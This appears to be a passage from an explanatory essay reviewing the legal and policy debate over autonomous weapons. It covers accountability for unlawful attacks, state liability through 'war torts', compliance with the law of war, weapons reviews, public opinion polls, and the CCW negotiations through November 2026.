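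These questions would matter to the colonel, who could easily defend launching the aircraft for a twenty-minute flight over a road closed to civilians, but not letting it search for two days along a bus route. In a separate article, Schmitt (2013) added that using an autonomous weapon would be unlawful if commanders could expect a human-controlled one to do less harm to civilians, with no loss of military effect and no significant risk to its operator. The colonel might therefore also have to explain why a remotely piloted drone would not have been adequate.

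A reckless decision can be a crime, though a merely unreasonable one may not be. Crootof thinks prosecutors would have an easy case against someone who recklessly deployed in a city a weapon that cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The Red Cross commentary on the Additional Protocols describes recklessness as accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it. Human Rights Watch left out recklessness when it wrote that only someone intending a crime could be directly responsible. The statute of the International Criminal Court partly supports that claim, because its general rule requires "intent and knowledge", a stricter standard than other tribunals have applied.

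Recklessness complicates the argument from unpredictability. Someone who sends a weapon near civilians when nobody can tell what it will attack is reckless and can be liable. If the weapon is dependable, commanders can foresee most of what it will do. The accountability gap is therefore widest when a weapon is reliable enough that a commander can launch it without being reckless, but it still occasionally fails. Crootof thinks such failures are inevitable, because accidents eventually happen in any complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, and war makes them more likely.

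In reply, Human Rights Watch (2016) told delegates in Geneva that it would be "unfair and legally challenging" to hold a commander responsible for something that no one could have known in advance. *Making the Case* added that deciding to deploy a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack, because conditions can change in between. Schmitt and Thurnher would agree that conditions can change, which is why they emphasized elapsed time. But they hold that a long delay counts against the commander, while Human Rights Watch holds that it makes the commander harder to convict. Both can be true, depending on whether the commander should have expected the change.

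Other critics questioned how much accountability matters. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued in 2013 that it would be wrong to give up real reductions in battlefield harm just to ensure that a human could always be held accountable. Human Rights Watch answered that accountability is a legal obligation and that it deters future violations. This answer depends on the lost deterrence causing more deaths than the machines prevented, which neither side could demonstrate for weapons not yet in use.

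In *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general who teaches law at Duke University, replied directly to *Mind the Gap*. He objected to its complaint that neither criminal nor civil law "guarantees" adequate accountability. He argued that no one can guarantee it, but that the existing legal tools are sufficient and apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any others. He is right that a guarantee is too high a standard. Whether the tools are sufficient depends on what one wants from them, because they can be used to hold a reckless officer liable, but not a careful one whose weapon kills unlawfully.

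### Making the state pay

Rebecca Crootof, then completing a doctorate in law at Yale, agreed with Human Rights Watch that autonomous weapons left a gap in criminal liability, but she disagreed about the ban. Some lawyers had proposed closing the gap by making it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon negligently. Crootof opposed this because lethal accidents are common in war and the rule would be hard to confine to one kind of weapon. She argued that soon "every commander would be a war criminal" and prosecutions would look political.

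Her alternative was to recognise "war torts", serious violations of humanitarian law for which a state must pay whether or not any individual is guilty. For autonomous weapons the liability would be strict, so the state would pay even if it had taken every precaution. Under a negligence rule, victims bear the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Making the state bear that cost gives it a reason to use the weapons less often as well as more carefully.

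Human Rights Watch had already rejected no-fault compensation, but some of its objections don't apply to Crootof's proposal. A war tort requires a violation of the law, so a finding against the state would acknowledge that the bus passengers suffered a wrong. Liability could also deter violations, since governments decide which weapons to buy. The objection that governments would not agree is harder to answer. After Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, the United States contested the court's jurisdiction. It settled in 1996 without admitting fault, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. Crootof points out that the United States had offered compensation within days of the attack, and suggests that states resist moral blame rather than payment. If so, they might accept her scheme, but the families would still not get the condemnation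 that Human Rights Watch wanted for them.

Crootof also doubted that human control would close the gap. Human Rights Watch told the 2016 meeting that the gap "relates directly" to the lack of meaningful human control. But a trained operator with good information and a well-tested weapon can approve an attack that goes wrong without committing a crime, even though the operator is identifiable and in charge.

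### The later debate and the 2019 principle

*Mind the Gap*'s account of the accountability problem has held up better than its call for a ban. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, wrote that the account "seems to be correct", but noted that some commentators disputed that call. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) still describes the problem as an "accountability vacuum" and links it to the right to a remedy.

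In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Marta Bo replies to Kevin Jon Heller, who had criticised how opponents of autonomous weapons write about human soldiers. Bo disputes the claims that the machines will be far more accurate than people and that there will always be gaps in accountability for targeting mistakes. Her position does not fit neatly on either side of the earlier debate, because someone can distrust the weapons and still think the law can deal with their errors.

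Governments were interested in accountability from the start. In 2014 India asked whether meaningful human control was enough to connect autonomy with accountability. The United Kingdom opposed a ban in 2015 because it considered existing humanitarian law sufficient.

In November 2019 the states party to the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles are not binding, and the one on human responsibility was easy to accept, since Human Rights Watch and its critics already agreed that no one could put a robot on trial. It would stop the army in the example from blaming the aircraft, but the families would still not know whether the colonel, the manufacturer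 or the government has to answer for the attack on the bus.

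## The objections to a ban, and what states decided

*Making the Case* answers sixteen objections to a ban, which it calls "contentions". Each entry gives the critics' view in one sentence, then a short rebuttal and a longer analysis. The first eight concern the dangers of the weapons and the rest concern the treaty. Some entries restate the earlier arguments about human rights, morality and accountability. Others deal with claims that a ban would take away a military advantage, that states must define the weapons before they negotiate, or that a ban on development would hold back self-driving cars.

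The format suits diplomats who hear an objection in a session and want an answer the same day. But Human Rights Watch wrote both the objections and the replies, and the critics' own articles usually state the objections better.

### Whether machines can obey the law of war

Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, argued that *Losing Humanity* had underestimated the technology. Modern sensors can measure an object's shape and speed, identify its engine, intercept its signals and watch it for a long time. The law requires attackers to hold fire when a reasonable attacker would hesitate, and Schmitt thought software could estimate that doubt, with people setting the threshold for holding fire. The estimated probability that a target was lawful would fall if the figure was child-sized and rise if it was firing a weapon.

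Proportionality in the wartime sense is harder. Armies already have a formal method for estimating civilian casualties, based on blast, precision and nearby buildings. But Schmitt conceded that machines were unlikely to judge military advantage well in the near future. He suggested that a commander could set a low limit on civilian harm for each type of target, such as a tank, and the software could raise it somewhat if it found a concentration of tanks. He added that the law requires reasonableness, not perfection, and that people also make mistakes. In 1994, American fighter pilots made a close visual pass over two US Army helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down.

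Human Rights Watch replied much as it had about policing. It argued that telling a fighter from a civilian depends on reading intention, and that people can do this because they identify with other people, unlike machines, which "must be programmed in advance".

The claim about programming is much less convincing now than when it was made. The leading AI systems of 2026 respond, often sensibly, to cases that nobody described to them in advance. They can look at a video, say what the people in it seem to be doing and suggest why. Whatever happens inside them, they do this without a human upbringing, so reading intention probably does not require one.

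A battlefield is much harder for a model to interpret than an ordinary video. A weapon might have a second or two to tell, through smoke, whether a soldier is surrendering or reaching for a grenade, while the enemy tries to fool it. A model can also be wrong with high confidence about what someone is doing, as in the wheelchair test. Schmitt pointed out that fighters have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, and nobody calls human-operated weapons indiscriminate because of it. But a trick that fools one copy of a program will probably fool every copy, while the same disguise may not fool every soldier.

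Human Rights Watch can therefore still say that nobody has shown these weapons to be reliable enough, but not that the way machines work makes such reliability impossible. This weakens the objection about distinction and the part of the right-to-life argument that relied on the same premise. The arguments from dignity and accountability, the worry about autocrats and the fear of an arms race do not depend on that premise. Progress in AI strengthens the objection that these weapons would be unpredictable, because learned behaviour is harder to predict than a written rule. *Making the Case* objects both that machines can only follow instructions and that machines which learn would be unpredictable. These objections can both be right if they apply to different machines.

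Proportionality remains difficult because there is no accepted formula for comparing civilian harm with military advantage, as Anderson and Waxman pointed out in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* in 2013. This problem has little to do with computing. A model could imitate commanders' past decisions, but there would be no agreed standard for checking its answers in hard cases.

The disagreement continues. *Beyond the Ban*, an article comparing autonomous weapons with human soldiers, calls those who insist that the machines will never comply "techno-pessimists". In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) doubted that he and his critics would ever agree about the weapons' potential.

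### Deserts, the high seas and missile defence

A weapon that cannot recognise civilians may still be lawful where there are none. Schmitt gave the examples of a tank formation in a remote desert and warships far from shipping lanes. The law distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Schmitt illustrated this with the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, which were lawful against troops in open desert but not against cities. Anderson and Waxman expected early autonomous weapons to follow simple rules, such as never firing if a person is within a set distance of the target.

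Human Rights Watch answered that one can imagine a lawful use for almost any condemned weapon. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, had also cited isolated targets in the desert, but armies then used the weapons in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This is one of the best replies in the report, because it rests on what armies did and Human Rights Watch had investigated both cases itself. Schmitt's own example also supports it, since Iraq had desert targets available but repeatedly fired its Scuds at cities.

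The comparison is imperfect because an autonomous weapon, unlike a cluster bomb, could carry a map and a timer that keep it out of a village. Schmitt thought that a weapon unable to recognise civilians would need limits like these. They would help a careful army avoid mistakes, but an army that wanted to attack the village could change the map.

The two sides differ mainly over what to call missile-defence systems. Heller (2023) describes the Phalanx gun as an autonomous weapon that navies have long used. Human Rights Watch exempts such systems as "automatic", and in explaining why, it concedes that confining a weapon to one setting sometimes works.

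### Existing law and weapons reviews

Schmitt argued that if the weapons could not meet the legal standards, they were already unlawful and a ban would add nothing. Human Rights Watch replied that a treaty would make the rule clear, stigmatize the weapons and influence even states that did not join. The treaty would also cover development and production, whereas the law of war mostly governs use. The point about development is the most persuasive, because by the time a court could rule on an attack, the weapon would be in many arsenals.

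Critics also pointed to weapons reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". In theory, an unlawful autonomous weapon would fail this review and never reach the troops.

Human Rights Watch objected that fewer than 30 states were known to hold reviews. The figure comes from a 2016 briefing paper by Article 36, a British group named after the provision that requires the reviews and a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The low number is less worrying if it includes the countries that build advanced weapons. The United States holds reviews although it has not joined the Protocol.

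Human Rights Watch also wrote that there were "no known examples" of a state halting a weapon because it had failed a review. But reviews evidently can stop a weapon. Anderson and Waxman, in a paper that *Making the Case* cites repeatedly, had written that Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s and, reportedly, some cyber weapons later.

Weapons reviews are still a poor substitute for a treaty. States need not publish their reviews and no outside body monitors them, so a government can approve its own weapon in secret, and two governments can reach opposite conclusions about the same machine. The reviews also cover only warfare, not policing. At the April 2016 meeting, the United States proposed a non-binding document on how to conduct reviews. Human Rights Watch called discussion of reviews a distraction in that forum. This was a sensible campaign tactic, but it does not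 show that better reviews would fail.

### Control before the attack

In 2014 Israel told CCW states that people already exercise judgment over a weapon when they design, test and deploy it, so a separate requirement for human control was unnecessary. Schmitt and Thurnher had similarly argued in *Out of the loop* that humans would still make the subjective decisions the law requires, but would make them earlier.

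The April 2016 memorandum by Human Rights Watch and IHRC took the opposite view and insisted on control over each attack. A person with that control can judge the situation at the time, and may be able to step in if someone hacks the weapon or it malfunctions. *Making the Case* added that parts of a large program can interact in ways nobody tested, and that a system that keeps learning may change after its designers finish it.

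The memorandum cites precedents from older treaties. The best is the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which prohibits antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off but allows those that a soldier detonates by remote control. The Hague Convention of 1907 on sea mines is less helpful to its case. It allowed unanchored mines if they became harmless within an hour after the person laying them lost control, even though nobody controls which ship such a mine hits during that hour. The drafters accepted a limit set in advance, which is closer to Israel's position than to that of Human Rights Watch. The memorandum also cites biological weapons, but these are uncontrollable because their effects spread, which is a different problem from a machine choosing the target.

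Unpredictability is a good reason to distrust human control that ends at launch, but a weaker reason to require a human decision for every attack, since a weapon with a narrow task and ten minutes to perform it may be quite predictable. It is also unclear what counts as one attack, because an officer who orders the destruction of ten vehicles in a column may have made one decision or ten.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC counted at least nine states that mentioned human control at the 2014 meeting and at least 27 in 2015. The Czech delegation supported the idea but said the challenge was to establish what it "would entail". Diplomats had still not settled this by May 2025, when Human Rights Watch (2025) was responding to questions about whether control had to be direct. The phrase under discussion had by then become "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

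### Too early, or impossible

Anderson and Waxman thought it too soon to say what machines would never be able to do. They argued that a ban would avoid the risks of autonomous weapons but carried a less visible risk, because it might prevent the development of automation that spares civilians. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they called it "especially pernicious" to ban research before knowing its benefits. Like Human Rights Watch, they considered the issue urgent, but instead of a ban they wanted the United States and its partners to begin working out shared standards at once, before designs became difficult to change.

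Human Rights Watch answered with the precautionary principle, which also requires that prevention be cost-effective. In judging cost-effectiveness, it counted only the expense of negotiating and implementing a treaty. It left out Anderson and Waxman's concern, the civilian lives that better weapons might have spared.

The main precedent for a ban was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which Human Rights Watch (2015) had presented as a model in *Precedent for Preemption*. The protocol shows that CCW states can agree by consensus to ban a weapon before armies deploy it. But it forbids only the use and transfer of these lasers, while Human Rights Watch wanted to prohibit the development and production of autonomous weapons as well. Blinding lasers were also easier to give up, because the protocol defines them by a single effect, permanent blindness, and armies had other ways to fight. Autonomy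 can be added to almost any weapon, and several major powers expect a lot from it. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the two kinds of weapon differ but thought the revolutionary nature of autonomous weapons strengthened the case for a ban, though it also makes states less willing to agree to one.

Anderson and Waxman thought a ban would probably fail. When a new weapon gives one side a large advantage, others tend to adopt it, and prohibitions can give way to rules about use, as happened with submarines and military aircraft. They accepted that the ban on poison gas had largely held, but called the landmine treaty "very much the exception". Human Rights Watch pointed out that opponents had also dismissed the landmine and cluster munitions treaties as impossible. But willing states negotiated both treaties outside the CCW, without needing everyone's consent. The two treaties are good evidence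 that a treaty is possible, but not that the countries building autonomous weapons would join it.

### The Martens Clause and the polls

Human Rights Watch made one legal argument that did not require proving that the weapons would break any particular rule. It relied on the Martens Clause, which applies standards of humanity and public conscience to cases that treaties do not cover. Schmitt and Thurnher regarded the clause as a failsafe for gaps in the law, and thought it very unlikely that a weapon would comply with all other rules but violate the clause.

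Human Rights Watch argued that the Martens Clause applies to autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with them. It said that humanity requires compassion, which machines lack, and that the public finds the weapons shocking. But the rules of distinction and proportionality already apply to every weapon, including new ones. If a weapon were covered only when a treaty dealt specifically with it, the clause would apply to nearly every new weapon. Human Rights Watch's more cautious fallback was that the clause only guides the interpretation of unclear rules, but an aid to interpretation cannot create a ban. The clause is more useful as a reason for states to make new law. Experts at Red Cross meetings used it this way in the debate over blinding lasers, when governments did not agree that existing law already prohibited them.

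The evidence about public conscience came from two surveys. In 2015 the Open Roboethics Initiative polled 1,002 people from 54 countries, and 56 percent opposed developing and using the weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter commissioned a poll of 1,000 Americans, and 68 percent of those who had a view were opposed.

The American poll is the better of the two. The polling company YouGov matched and weighted its online panel to resemble the national population, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. But the 68 percent excludes people without a view, so the share of all respondents who objected was lower. Human Rights Watch also highlighted that 73 percent of active-duty military personnel were opposed. A representative sample of 1,000 American adults would include only about six people on active duty, so that figure means very little unless the pollsters sought out more of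 them.

The international survey cannot support the claim in *Making the Case* that "populations around the world" share these moral concerns, because it averaged fewer than 19 people per country and Human Rights Watch did not explain how the pollsters found them. Some respondents also gave apparently inconsistent answers, since 67 percent wanted an international ban but only 56 percent opposed developing and using the weapons.

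Opinion also changes with the circumstances. In two survey experiments published in 2016 by Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, Americans became more supportive of developing the weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect US troops. A government at war would tell its public these things. The polls show that many people dislike the idea when first asked about it, but they don't establish a settled public conscience against the weapons.

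### From a ban to a mixed treaty

In 2016 Human Rights Watch rejected regulation as an alternative to a ban. It argued that once armies had the weapons, they would be tempted to use them outside the places where regulations allowed it. Repressive governments could also acquire the weapons and remove the restrictions from the software. Under regulation, outsiders would have to investigate every use to decide whether it complied, whereas under a ban any use would be a violation. A ban would also attach more stigma to the weapons.

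In April 2018, Wareham's *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) still called for a ban on development, production and use. Four days later, Wareham delivered another statement, in which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) said that states should agree on an acceptable level of human control and prohibit weapons that fell below it. That wording leaves room for rules about weapons that meet the required level. By 2025, Human Rights Watch wanted a mixture of prohibitions and regulations, which it set out in *A Hazard to Human Rights*.

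This was less of a retreat than it may seem. The weapons that Human Rights Watch wanted banned rather than regulated in 2016 are still on the prohibited list, which now also includes systems that target people. The regulated weapons are those under human control, which the 2016 ban would not have covered.

Even so, Human Rights Watch's old objections now apply to part of its own proposal. Someone would have to check whether an army kept a regulated weapon within its limits, and a government could alter the weapon's software after buying it. Inspectors might find it hard to tell a prohibited weapon from a permitted one, because the difference can depend on how much an operator does. Human Rights Watch was right in 2016 that a ban on a whole category is easier to police, but few states supported one.

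### The Geneva talks after 2016

When *Making the Case* appeared, 14 states backed a preemptive ban, up from nine a year earlier. They included Cuba, Egypt, Mexico, Pakistan and the Holy See, but none of the six states that Human Rights Watch had named as developing such weapons. The Campaign counted 19 supporters by the end of the Review Conference in December 2016. The conference did not adopt a ban, but Human Rights Watch (2016) reported that the convention's 123 members had agreed to formalise their work the following year. They did so through the GGE.

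The GGE produced the non-binding principles of 2019 but no treaty. The American security think tank CNAS (2021) wrote that the lack of an agreed definition had hampered the talks. *Making the Case* had argued that a missing definition need not hamper talks, because negotiators of earlier treaties had left the detailed definitions until last. But those negotiators had already decided on a ban, which the GGE had not done.

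In December 2024 supporters of new rules took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted a resolution by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against and 15 states abstaining. The resolution led to the consultations in New York in 2025. Voting for more talks commits a government to very little, so the vote is better evidence of interest in the subject than of support for a ban.

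In late summer 2026, the GGE held its last session before the next Review Conference. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered the text good enough to start negotiations on. On 12 November, it warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failing to act decisively at the conference would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

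Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots reported the level of support in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Ninety-eight is seven times the number of states that backed a ban in 2016, but the demand is looser, since a binding instrument could still allow much that a ban would prohibit. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

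The talks ended shortly before five in the morning on 21 November, after states failed in an all-night session to overcome Russia's objections. They agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on the weapons and gave experts two years to draw up the text. The Guardian described this as a collapse and The Science Diplomat as an advance. Both have a point, because the convention's members have agreed for the first time to write rules on these weapons, but any of the 128 can block the text, and they left open whether it would be legally binding. Human Rights Watch had asked for a mandate to negotiate new law, but this mandate does not require states to make any.
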